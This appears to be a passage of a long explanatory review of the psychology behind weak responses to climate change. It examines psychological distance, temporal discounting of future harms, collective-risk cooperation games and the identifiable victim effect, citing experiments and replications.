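Reluctance to act on climate change may lead people to see it as distant, rather than the other way around. Wang and colleagues suggest that distancing themselves from climate change can relieve people of fear, guilt and a sense that they should act. Someone who has decided to keep flying, for example, may find it comfortable to think of climate change as a problem for another century. In one interview study that Keller and colleagues reviewed, residents of a flood-prone area sometimes distanced themselves deliberately because the consequences were overwhelming. If reluctance to act makes people feel distant from climate change, messages that make it feel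 closer will not remove that reluctance.

Something else, such as political identity or temperament, may make people both feel distant from climate change and care less about it. Wang and colleagues note that people who think more about future consequences also tend to see climate change as close, and other research has linked thinking about the future to support for environmentalism.

Some of the link may come from the questionnaires. Almost half of the correlational questionnaire studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed measured all four kinds of distance, including how uncertain climate change seems, and more than half combined several kinds into one score. People who doubt that climate change is real will score as "distant" on such a scale and will rarely pay to prevent it. Their answers strengthen the correlation but reflect disbelief in the problem. Langlais and colleagues' finding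 that the strength of the link depended on the scale and the kinds of distance a study used fits this explanation.

### Were the messages too weak?

The explanations so far suggest that feeling distant from climate change does little to cause inaction. But it may have an effect that the experiments missed because they did not make people feel much closer. In *‘Going the distance’?* (2024), Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues note that experiments often fail to reduce perceived distance by much.

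If the whole survey correlation is causal, reducing a person's felt distance by one standard deviation raises climate action by 0.24 standard deviations. The average experiment raised action by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is what we would expect if it had reduced felt distance by a quarter of a standard deviation. A short text could plausibly produce a shift that small, and on these assumptions the surveys and experiments do not conflict. If the average experiment had reduced felt distance by half a standard deviation, the expected effect would be 0.12, twice what Langlais and colleagues found, and part of the correlation would need another explanation.

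The near-zero average is therefore better evidence against messages that try to make climate change feel closer than against the idea that distance matters. By the same arithmetic, even if distance does matter, a campaign message would have to reduce felt distance by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large change, to raise action by a *d* of only 0.2. The reduction needed may be somewhat smaller, because random error in the questionnaires probably makes the survey correlation too low.

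Several experiments have struggled to make people feel closer to climate change in the first place. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, tried to reduce social distance and distance in time, but people's sense of distance responded inconsistently.

Zhang, Xu and McCauley (2025), in *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, tested local and distant messages in Texas. They chose the state because it is politically diverse and because many residents had recently lived through extreme weather, which they expected to strengthen the local message. They recruited 847 adults in March 2023 and kept the 472 who finished the survey and passed two attention checks. Some participants read about climate impacts in Texas, some about impacts far away, and a control group read neither. Here too, the texts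 did not significantly change how distant climate change felt, nor did they significantly change risk perception, support for policies or intentions to cut emissions.

Yet the Texans who already felt closer to climate change were more engaged with it, whichever text they read. The experiment thus reproduced the gap between the two meta-analyses in a single group of people. Zhang and colleagues had warned beforehand that a local message might have little effect, because many Americans have recently been through a climate disaster close to home and may already think climate change is near.

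Surveys and experiments may also be measuring different things. Construal level theory treats distance as a state of mind that can change from one moment to the next. Wang and colleagues point out that a person can think of biodiversity loss as the extinction of the western black rhino one moment and as ecological degradation the next. Survey researchers treat distance as a fairly stable belief about who will suffer and when. An experimenter who gets people to picture a local flood for five minutes may change their state of mind without changing that belief.

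### The case for stronger interventions

Langlais and colleagues estimate that under optimal conditions, proximising could have effects above *r* = .10 on people's intentions to act, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. They recommend improving the methods of reducing distance rather than abandoning the approach, and combining them with help in turning intentions into behaviour.

Their 2024 experiment supports this view. Combining several techniques to make climate change feel closer led to greater risk perception, stronger emotions and more engagement in cutting emissions, according to a summary by their laboratory, LPCN. They think closeness has to be relevant to people's own experience to have this effect. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, also report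 that reducing distance made people more motivated to exert effort against climate change. In one international tournament of 11 interventions, a distance-reducing exercise raised belief that climate change is a threat the most.

The estimate for optimal conditions calls for some caution because Langlais and colleagues describe the analysis behind it as exploratory, meaning they did not commit to it before seeing the data. A search through varied experiments for the most favourable conditions tends to pick out some that did well by luck. The estimate also concerns what people say they intend to do, and people often don't act on their intentions.

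Stronger interventions may not work by making climate change feel closer either. By the arithmetic above, a *d* of 0.2 would require a very large change in how close people feel. More likely, an intervention built around someone's own experience works because it is also more vivid, frightening or interesting than an ordinary text. Campaigners could still use it, but its success would be poor evidence that distance was making people care less.

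Ben Newell makes a related objection in the UNSW article. The share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24 percent in 2018 to 42 percent in 2022, almost certainly in part because of the 2019–20 bushfires. Newell doubts that saying the fires reduced psychological distance adds anything to the plainer explanation that people saw the country burn and became worried. He thinks researchers should stop treating distance as an obstacle to action.

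### Place or social group?

A flood in India is distant from a German in two ways, since it happens far away and it happens to foreigners. Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory concerns the second. It holds that people sort others into groups they belong to and groups they do not, and then favour their own. Experiments have found such favouritism even when the groups are arbitrary. On this account, a German might do less about the Indian flood because the victims are outsiders, regardless of how far away they live.

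Most studies cannot separate the two explanations. If British participants read about climate impacts in either Britain or Bangladesh, the place and the people affected both differ, and the severity of the harm may too. Heinz and colleagues mention an experiment that compared beetle infestations in nearby forests with melting polar ice. People also tend to think environmental problems are worse in faraway places, which could increase their concern and cancel out any effect of distance.

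Heinz and colleagues tried to isolate each factor. In April 2020 they recruited 450 German residents online and kept the 383 who met their quality checks. Everyone read some general information about climate change and floods, and then an interview in which a flood victim described the damage and how it felt. The researchers had assembled the text from real interviews, and it was the same for everyone. Only the victim's name and home changed, along with a map:

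- Paul Weber in Rhüden, a small German town;
- Samudra Sudarshan in Hatipara, an Indian town of similar size;
- Samudra Sudarshan in Rhüden.

Participants then wrote a short newspaper article about the flood, partly to make sure they had noticed where it happened and to whom. Almost all could still identify the name and country at the end.

The researchers measured three responses. Participants could donate up to 5 euros of their payment to atmosfair, an organisation that finances carbon offsets. They could leave an email address to receive a link to a climate petition. They also rated 12 climate policies for Germany, including higher carbon taxes, a ban on domestic flights and a speed limit on motorways.

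When Paul Weber told the story, 31 percent of participants left their email address for the petition, compared with 17 percent when Samudra Sudarshan told it from India. The narrator's name and location had no detectable effect on donations or on support for the policies.

With about 130 people in each group, the gap of 14 percentage points is imprecise. Allowing for chance, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4 to 24 points. The result held up when the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes and when they adjusted for age, income and previous experience of flooding. They only collected the addresses, so they could not see whether anyone signed the petition.

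The version that placed Samudra Sudarshan in Rhüden separated the effect of place from that of social group. Participants were about as willing to leave their address for him as for Paul Weber, so the Indian name made no detectable difference. They were less willing when the same man lived in Hatipara, which suggests that place affected their willingness rather than social group.

Moving the man to India also made him seem socially more distant, so the separation was not perfect. Participants rated how far they and the victim belonged to the same social group on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.16 for Paul Weber, 2.77 for Samudra Sudarshan in Germany and 1.96 for Samudra Sudarshan in India. But these ratings did not predict who left an address, and the effect of place remained when the researchers took them into account. Participants also felt less affected by climate change themselves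 after reading about the Indian flood, but this did not explain the effect of place either.

The experiment therefore gave little support to social identity theory, although one question about belonging to "the same social group" is a crude test. The researchers also looked for an effect of racism, and found that the tenth of participants with the most racist attitudes supported climate policies less when the victim in Rhüden had an Indian name. This is weak evidence, because it was the only significant result among six such comparisons and it depended on 46 people. Even if racism made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result in six independent comparisons.

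### Why only the petition?

Heinz and colleagues think distance affected the petition because leaving an address takes almost no effort. A donation costs money, and the policies would have imposed real costs on participants if Germany had adopted them. On this view, a story can change an easy decision, but people base expensive ones on other things, such as their budget or their politics. The household in Ohio faces an expensive decision, so the experiment gives little reason to think that distance explains its refusal.

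This explanation came after the result, however. Rating a policy in an online survey takes little effort, so if distance affects low-effort actions, it should have affected the ratings too. Heinz and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflected settled party loyalties, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this. The petition result may also be partly due to chance.

The experiment does not cleanly test whether Germans give less weight to harm in India, because none of the three actions would help the man in the interview. Signing a petition for climate protection, for example, supports lower emissions, which would protect Germans and Indians alike. A person who cared only about Germans would therefore have the same reason to sign in every condition. The lower figure for the Indian flood may reflect discounting in the strict sense, if participants thought of climate policy as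 a way to help foreigners and gave that less weight. But it may instead mean that a flood in Germany was more alarming because it reminded them of what could happen to their own homes.

Kyselá and colleagues, as described by Heinz and colleagues, found that people supported public spending on reducing climate risks equally whether it would reduce the risks nationally or globally. A global reduction also protects the respondent's own country, so this result cannot show that people give foreigners equal weight. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest as soon as the benefits go beyond their border.

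### When a local message backfires

Making climate change seem closer can also reduce people's willingness to act. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Vermont residents read about a flood in Vermont, a flood in Pakistan, or no flood. Participants who gave more importance to their own success, comfort and power were less willing to help the environment after reading about the Vermont flood than after reading about the Pakistani flood or no flood. Those who gave more importance to other people and nature were more willing to act, whichever flood they read about.

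The result is surprising because a flood at home gives a selfish person more reason to worry than a distant one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that campaigns usually present environmental action as altruism, so people who value their own success may take the message as an attack on their values. Construal level theory offers another explanation. If nearness makes people think about practical details, self-interested readers may think mainly about what they would have to give up.

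The backfire may not happen in all groups. The Vermont sample was very liberal, and the Texas experiment was partly meant to include a wider range of political views. In Texas, the local text had no significant effect on average. The link between feeling close to climate change and planning to act was weaker among Texans who valued their own success and comfort more.

Political backlash is just as hard to predict. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, Republicans were less willing to take conservation measures after reading a text that presented Lyme disease as a current problem caused by humans. In another, making climate change seem nearer raised perceived risk among liberals and moderates but not conservatives. Yet Heinz and colleagues, who reviewed a partly different set of experiments, report that conservatives usually respond more strongly than others to messages about nearby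 effects. These findings may conflict because conservatives differ from one another, or because the messages differed in ways unrelated to distance.

A local message can convince people that climate change threatens them without helping people in other countries. A leaflet about flooding in Ohio might persuade a household that its own street is in danger, and the household may then vote for a new flood wall in Ohio but still refuse to pay for one in Pakistan. In *Comprendre et Encourager l'adhésion aux principes de Justice Climatique*, part of the PROXI-JUST research project, Saillot, Langlais and Sénémeaud raise a similar concern about inequality within a country. They suggest that focusing people on their own climate risks could make them less aware that the risks are unequal, and so reduce support for collective measures that redistribute resources to the most vulnerable. This is still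 a hypothesis, but it is a reason to measure how making climate change feel closer affects concern for other people as well as concern about climate change.

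## How much less do people weigh harms that come later?

Climate policy imposes costs now to prevent harm that will mostly come later. Temporal discounting, the tendency to give less weight to later outcomes, could therefore weaken support for climate policy even among people who know how bad the harm will be. Researchers measure it by asking people to choose between sooner and later outcomes, such as $250 today or a larger sum in a year. Estimates range from very steep discounting to none, partly because studies differ in who receives the benefit and how researchers word the question.

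### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Economists usually assume that the discount rate stays the same however long the delay, a model they call exponential discounting. Its formula is

PV = *H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *H* is the size of the harm, *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the harm occurs. PV is the present value, meaning the amount of harm today that would count for as much. For a million dollars of flood damage 100 years from now, the present value depends enormously on the rate:

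| Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | $370,000 |
| 3 percent | $52,000 |
| 7 percent | $1,150 |

At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, it would not be worth spending $1,200 today to prevent a million dollars of damage a century from now. Which rate governments should use is partly a moral question, separate from the question of which rates people actually use.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential model in 1937, but he did not claim that it described how people behave or how they should behave (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). Other economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest. Experiments have since contradicted almost every assumption of the model in at least some situations.

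The assumption of a constant rate matters most for climate change. Many experiments find that people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, which researchers call hyperbolic discounting. A common formula is PV = *H* / (1 + *m* × *t*), where *m* is higher for more impatient people. The table compares the two formulas for a million dollars of damage, with rates chosen so that both give the same discount in the first year.

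| Delay | Exponential (*r* = 10 percent) | Hyperbolic (*m* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $909,000 | $909,000 |
| 10 years | $386,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 years | $73 | $91,000 |

Hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future far more weight than exponential discounting does, but it also leads people to change their minds. Suppose a city can build a flood wall for $100 million that will prevent $150 million of damage ten years after construction. Voters with an *m* of 0.1 are deciding today whether to build it in 50 years. They value the cost at $16.7 million today and the benefit at $21.4 million, so they approve. Fifty years later, voters with the same preferences count the full $100 million cost but value the benefit at only $75 million, so they cancel the wall. An exponential discounter would make the same decision both times. Hyperbolic discounting could help explain why someone supports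 an emissions target for 2050 but opposes a fuel tax this year, although such a person may simply expect others to pay for the target.

Viscusi and Huber (2006), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of Public Goods*, asked 2,914 Americans to make five choices each between policies. They found that people discounted environmental quality hyperbolically, meaning that the yearly discount rate fell as the delay grew. Some economists think part of this pattern comes from people's doubts that later rewards will arrive.

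### One's own future and other people's

Most discounting experiments concern the participant's own future, but many of the people today's emissions will harm have not been born. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes between discounting one's own future wellbeing and discounting that of other people in the future. We can't infer much about how people discount others' wellbeing from how they discount their own.

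One reason is that impatience works differently when the benefits come after a person's death. A woman who takes $250 today instead of $300 next year avoids a year of waiting. If she pays to prevent a flood in 2150 or 2200, she will not live to see the benefit in either case, so impatience gives her no reason to care less about the later flood.

Discounting other people's future also differs morally from discounting your own. Someone who spends her pension early bears the consequences herself, whereas people in 2150 will bear the consequences of her emissions. *Climate Change and Future Generations* (2011), a law article, raises this objection to economists who infer concern for future generations from how much people save. People save mainly to pay for their own later lives, and savings figures leave out what parents spend on raising and educating their children.

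North Americans and Europeans tend to be optimistic about their own future but pessimistic about their group's, according to a review in *Cognition in Climate Change* of research on how people think about time (Bertoli, De Cesaris and colleagues, 2025). Someone who chooses a smaller sum now over a larger one next year may expect to be better off by then and need the money less. The same person may expect later generations to be worse off, which would be a reason to give their losses more weight.

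### Money, air quality and health

In earlier studies, between 30 and 50 percent of participants did not discount environmental risks at all. Hendrickx and Nicolaij (2004) attributed this partly to ethical concerns, since a person may think it wrong to care less about pollution merely because it comes later. In *Discounting Future Green*, Hardisty and Weber (2009) pointed out that such results are hard to compare with those for money. The environmental studies tended to involve losses, often to other people, while the financial ones involved gains to the participant, and people discount gains more steeply than losses.

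The researchers therefore designed scenarios that were as similar as possible. In their first study, 65 American adults imagined winning $250 in a lottery now or another amount in a year, and getting a $250 parking fine that they could pay now or later. In one environmental scenario, a county government planned to change its pollution rules temporarily, which would make the air cleaner or dirtier for 21 days starting immediately, or for a different length of time starting in a year. The researchers varied the later option until each person valued the two equally.

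On average, participants valued winning $250 now as much as winning $337.50 in a year, but considered paying $250 now only as bad as paying $265 in a year. Similarly, they valued 21 days of cleaner air now as much as 31 days in a year, but considered 21 days of dirtier air now only as bad as 23 days in a year.

Hardisty and Weber repeated the comparison with 118 people from areas with some of the worst air in the United States and added scenarios about illness and recovery. The table shows the increase in each outcome that would make up for a one-year delay.

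| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 58 percent | 7 percent |
| Air quality | 45 percent | 13 percent |
| Health | 77 percent | −1 percent |

Whether the outcome was a gain or a loss affected discounting much more than whether it concerned money or clean air. People slightly preferred to be ill now rather than later. In both studies, at least a quarter of participants either did not discount losses of money or clean air, or preferred to get them over with.

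Climate damage is a loss, so the lower figures seem more relevant. Even at 13 percent a year, a million dollars of damage in 100 years would count as only about $5 today, but people discount at lower rates over longer delays. In a third study, 146 people judged 28 days of dirtier air now to be as bad as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten years. This implies a discount rate of 21 percent over one year but about 7.5 percent a year over ten, which is the hyperbolic pattern.

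In *Time preferences and risk aversion*, Ioannou and Sadeh (2016) gave participants choices with real consequences and also found no significant difference in how steeply they discounted money and environmental outcomes. Gong, Krantz and Weber, however, compared Chinese and American participants in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses More* and found that people discounted the benefits of using the environment more steeply than money. They discounted the value of the environment's existence about as much as money.

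These experiments provide little evidence about how people weigh harms to future generations. Hardisty and Weber told participants to consider only their personal preferences, and the changes in air quality lasted a few weeks. They also caution that they designed the scenarios to resemble financial choices, and that people probably discount real environmental outcomes differently.

### Do patient people care more about the environment?

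If impatience were a major cause of the weak response to climate change, people who are patient with money should also be patient about the environment. Hardisty and Weber found a link, but its strength varied widely. The correlation between patience for gains in money and patience for gains in air quality was 0.68 in the first study, 0.26 in the second and 0.21 in the third. For losses it was 0.38, 0.10 (which could easily be chance) and 0.42. A correlation of 0.21 means patience with money accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in patience about clean air. The first study's 0.68 came from only 31 people and is probably too high.

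Patience also seems to be related to climate action. In a large survey of American adults, Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk found that more patient people gave more to a climate charity. So did more altruistic people and those who believed that more of their fellow Americans were trying to fight climate change. These correlations do not show that making people more patient would make them give more.

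### Saving lives now or later

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991 about harm to other people. Respondents chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, and were told the government could afford only one. In one version, the first programme would save 100 lives now and the second would save 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers varied the delay and the number of later lives, then calculated how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

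| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8 percent |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2 percent |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4 percent |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8 percent |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8 percent |

The discount rate falls with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting, but the median respondent still valued a life in 100 years at only about a fortieth of a life today. Respondents disagreed strongly. Forty-seven percent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century, while about 10 percent chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people than the immediate one.

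Many respondents who always chose to save lives now expected the later programme to do less good than the question stated, and were not simply giving later lives less weight. When the researchers asked such people in the Washington area for their reasons, 31 percent said that better technology would save people in the future, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. In the model of the Ohio household, both groups had a lower *D* or *s*, but not necessarily a lower *w*. Another 32 percent said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference, or giving a harm less weight only because it is later.

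The answers also did not seem especially selfish. Forty percent of respondents in the national survey said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families, but they were no more likely than the others to choose the immediate programme. Respondents with children under 18 at home discounted more steeply over 25 years or longer, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while they were young.

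In 2003 Shane Frederick tested whether the wording of survey questions creates the apparent preference for people alive now. He gave 401 people different versions of a survey about present and future lives, and the discount rates varied dramatically between versions. Many versions showed no preference for the current generation. He argued that some wordings make people think about matters such as uncertainty, while others keep them from doing so. For example, a question about a programme that "will save" people in 25 years may make people doubt the programme will work, but that doubt doesn't arise when they are asked whether a death in 25 years matters as much as a death today.

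Wording also affects how much people discount money. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the sum in 30 years that would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000, a discount rate of almost 17 percent a year. When people were asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median answer was $50, a rate of about 2 percent. Because the two questions are mathematically equivalent, no single discount rate can describe both answers.

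Other surveys have found little discounting of future generations. *Climate Change and Future Generations* describes a Swedish study in which people judged how serious a leak from stored nuclear fuel would be if it occurred between ten thousand and a million years from now. Almost a third did not discount the later leaks at all, and the average rate among the rest was close to zero. But anyone who gives such distant harms much weight must have a tiny discount rate, because even 0.1 percent a year would reduce the weight of a harm in ten thousand years by more than 99.99 percent.

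Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) asked a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults to choose between life-saving or flood-protection policies that would benefit their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations to different degrees. Only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation. The question may have encouraged generosity, since it framed the choice as one of fairness between generations and mentioned children and grandchildren instead of strangers. Cropper and colleagues' question, by contrast, made it easy to favour the present for practical reasons. Neither question gives a true rate, but together the results make it hard to argue that people in rich countries consistently place little value on later lives.

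### The collective-risk game

Someone who values future lives may still do nothing, because one person's sacrifice has almost no effect on the climate. In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues designed a game around this problem. Six players receive 40 euros each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player anonymously puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a shared climate account. If the account reaches 120 euros by the end, all players keep the money they have left. If it falls short, they probably lose it all.

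A fair share was 20 euros, half of each player's money. In one version of the game, a group that missed the target had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. A player who gave nothing in a failing group could expect to keep only 4 euros, compared with 20 for a fair contributor in a successful group. Even so, only about half the groups reached the target. When the risk of loss was lower, groups generally failed. At a 10 percent risk, giving nothing made financial sense, because a player who did so could expect to keep 36 euros.

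Players in the original game received their money immediately, but the benefits of cutting emissions come much later. Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues designed to include the delay. The groups again had 40 euros per player and a target of 120 euros. Players could take home whatever they did not contribute, and a group that reached the target earned a further 45 euros for each member. The researchers varied what happened to this reward:

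- players received it the next day;
- players received it seven weeks later;
- the researchers spent it on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate and other people decades later.

According to *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), a press release from the Max Planck Society, seven of the ten groups with a next-day reward reached the target, but none of the 11 groups with the oak-tree reward did. If the two rewards had been equally motivating, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. Delaying the reward by seven weeks reduced cooperation less than offering oak trees did.

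Jacquet and colleagues interpret the result as discounting between generations, and Christoph Hauert, one of the researchers, said in UBC Science's *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* that "even groups gravitate towards instant gratification". But besides being delayed, the oak-tree reward was an environmental benefit instead of cash, and it went to other people. A player who cared equally about strangers today and strangers in 50 years, but more about herself than either, would contribute for the cash but not for the trees. In the Ohio household model, she would have a high *k* and no discounting at all. To isolate the effect of time, the experiment would have needed another group whose reward went to strangers immediately.

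The players were also less selfish than the failure rate suggests. The oak-tree groups contributed 57 euros on average, or about 9.50 euros per person, although nobody in the group would get anything back. That was almost a quarter of each player's money, so they placed some value on the distant benefit. But a group that missed the target failed completely, however much it gave, and one group fell just short with 116 euros.

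A different experiment came closer to isolating the effect of time. Researchers gave people at a university 7 dollars each to split with a later participant, whose share would grow by half. People left less for someone coming in six months than for someone coming the same day. Since the money went to someone else in both cases, selfishness alone cannot explain the difference. But some may have doubted that the later participant would turn up.

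Milinski and Stefania Innocenti used a newer version of the climate game to test whether players cooperate more when they suffer some of the damage early, as they should if delay is the main obstacle. Some groups faced costly climate events before the end of the game, but even repeated damage did not reliably strengthen cooperation, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*.

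### Voting on behalf of future players

Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak (2014) used a different game to find out who fails to cooperate with future groups. Five players share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so a purely selfish player takes 20.

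When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, mostly because a minority took far more than their sustainable share of 10 units. Five players can take 10 each and preserve the pool, but if one of them takes 20, the total rises to 60 and the pool is destroyed.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. These groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting let the majority restrain greedy players, since proposals of 20 from one or two of the five could not push the median above what the others wanted. It also reassured people who would hold back only if others did.

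The game suggests that a group can ruin the future even if most of its members give considerable weight to later people. The game is simplified, because players knew exactly how much they could safely take and restraint cost them at most half of their possible earnings. Voting also preserved the pool only when the result bound every player, whereas a national vote on emissions does not bind other countries.

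## Do people respond more to one named victim than to many unnamed ones?

Cropper and colleagues asked Americans to choose between saving 100 lives now and saving more lives later, and described the people to be saved only as numbers. Many psychologists think that describing victims this way itself weakens concern. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one specific person more than unnamed or statistical victims. If the effect is strong, people in rich countries may respond weakly to climate harms because they hear about the victims as statistics, whether those victims live in Ohio or Pakistan.

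Early experiments supported this idea. Larger ones have mostly found that naming a victim makes little or no difference to how much people give.

### Why climate victims are mostly statistical

Scientists can often estimate how many people climate change will kill, but they can seldom identify them. For example, nobody can say who in Faisalabad will be among the additional deaths projected for 2050, and some of those people have not been born yet.

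It is often impossible to name the victims of climate change even after the harm has happened. Suppose 100 people normally die in a city during a week in July, and 130 die during a heatwave. Nobody can tell which 30 would have survived a cooler week, because heat often kills by worsening heart and lung disease. Flood victims are easier to identify, but researchers can usually say only that climate change made a flood heavier or more likely. That makes it hard to show that a particular family lost its home because of emissions.

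### From Schelling to Rokia

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1968 article that the death of a particular person evokes guilt and awe, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, give the example of Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family over $700,000, which might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

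Comparing a named child with a statistic is a poor test of Schelling's idea, because donors may respond to details in the name and photograph, such as a girl's age or smile, rather than to the fact that she is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein therefore told donors nothing about the individual victim and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen.

In a laboratory experiment, 76 students started with $10 each, and half lost the money in a draw. Those who kept it could give some to one of the losers, identified only by a number. Students who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12. In a field experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh could give up to $5 towards a house for a poor family. They gave an average of $2.93 if the charity, Habitat for Humanity, had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not. Neither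 group knew which family would get the house.

The gaps had an effect size (*d*) of about 0.6 in the laboratory and 0.26 in the field, where the result was only just statistically significant. The people flood defences would protect are undetermined, like the family Habitat had yet to choose. If the finding is right, it should be easier to raise money for people a flood has already hit than for a wall to protect people from the next one.

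Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the effect of a name and a photograph in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006; usually cited as 2007, when it appeared in print). They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter about the charity Save the Children and an envelope in which they could leave any of the money. Some letters showed Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali who faced hunger. Others listed facts about food shortages, such as that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate food aid. A third version contained both.

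The 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 when the letter contained only Rokia's story, $1.14 when it contained only statistics about victims, and $1.43 when it contained both. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift by 40 percent.

Small and colleagues also tested whether thinking about the decision would make people more consistent. Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The table shows the average gifts.

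| | Rokia | Statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people treat the victims more equally, but only by cutting gifts to Rokia by more than half. In another experiment, some of the 165 participants did arithmetic before they read the letter, while others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". The arithmetic group gave less to Rokia, but the two groups' gifts to statistical victims did not differ significantly.

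Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thinking weakens sympathy for a named child but does not create sympathy for victims described by statistics. Their measurements support this only in part. In the experiment with the lesson, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. But feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (*r* = 0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39).

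### Psychic numbing and compassion fade

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the Rokia experiments, uses the term psychic numbing for the failure of feelings to keep up with the number of victims. In his model, people help when they pay attention to victims and picture them, because the images produce feelings that motivate action. People can easily picture one hungry child, but not a million.

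The milder version of this idea is that each additional victim adds less concern than the one before. If concern grew with the square root of the number of victims, for example, 100 victims would cause ten times as much concern as one. The stronger version is compassion fade, in which sympathy or giving falls as the number of victims rises, so that two children together receive less than one child alone.

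Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested whether Swedish students would give less as the number of children in need grew. In one experiment, 107 students received 70 kronor (about $10) at a time and decided how much to give to one, two or eight children, each shown with a name and photograph. They gave an average of 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The total fell by only 14 percent, but the amount per child fell to 2.7 kronor. Sensors on the students' faces also showed that the muscle used for smiling was most active when they saw a single child. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that helping one child feels good, and that this feeling fades as the number grows.

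Two other experiments compared one child with two. Students who only imagined giving offered 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. Students who gave real money gave 24.5 for one and 21.5 for two. The gap in real gifts is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks whether one child attracts more money than two but not the reverse.

In an experiment with imaginary gifts, compassion fade disappeared when the researchers presented the children as a family. Students offered an average of 20.0 kronor to eight unrelated children and 32.1 to eight children from one family, about as much as to a single child (31.8). These averages are imprecise because the 131 students were split into five groups.

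The best-known real case is Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who drowned in September 2015 on the way to Greece. After newspapers around the world printed photographs of his body, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020). When 700 refugees drowned the following May, there was much less coverage and politicians responded with less compassion. The number of victims may not be the only reason for the difference, since the public may also have grown tired of the crisis by then.

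### Larger studies find little or nothing

A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments found an average identifiable victim effect of *r* = .05, equivalent to *d* = 0.1. At that size, a random person who read about an identified victim would have only about a 53 percent chance of being more generous than a random person who read about unidentified ones. The three studies best able to detect a small effect found almost none, including one with 12,802 participants (*r* = .004).

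Even .05 was probably too high. When Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the data and corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell to .002. They also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment and found no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the original paper and records it as failed.

There is also doubt about whether a single victim attracts more help than a group. In 2005, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people offered more to save one sick child than to save eight, but only if they saw names and photographs. A 2024 replication used responses from 1,835 Americans who were recruited online and passed quality checks. Some read that a $500,000 drug could save one child, and others that it could save eight. They then said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate.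 The average was about $3 in every group. Neither the number of children nor the names and photographs made a detectable difference, although people offered slightly less if the named children were Russian.

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, suspected that the Rokia experiment had changed too many things at once. Only the letter about Rokia had a photograph and explained how a gift would help. It also told a story about one child, while the statistical letter listed facts about adults as well as children. Some donors may have preferred the letter about Rokia because they could see what their gift would achieve. In the model of the Ohio household, that would be a difference in *s*, the share of the benefit that people expect the scheme to deliver, not in the weight *w*.

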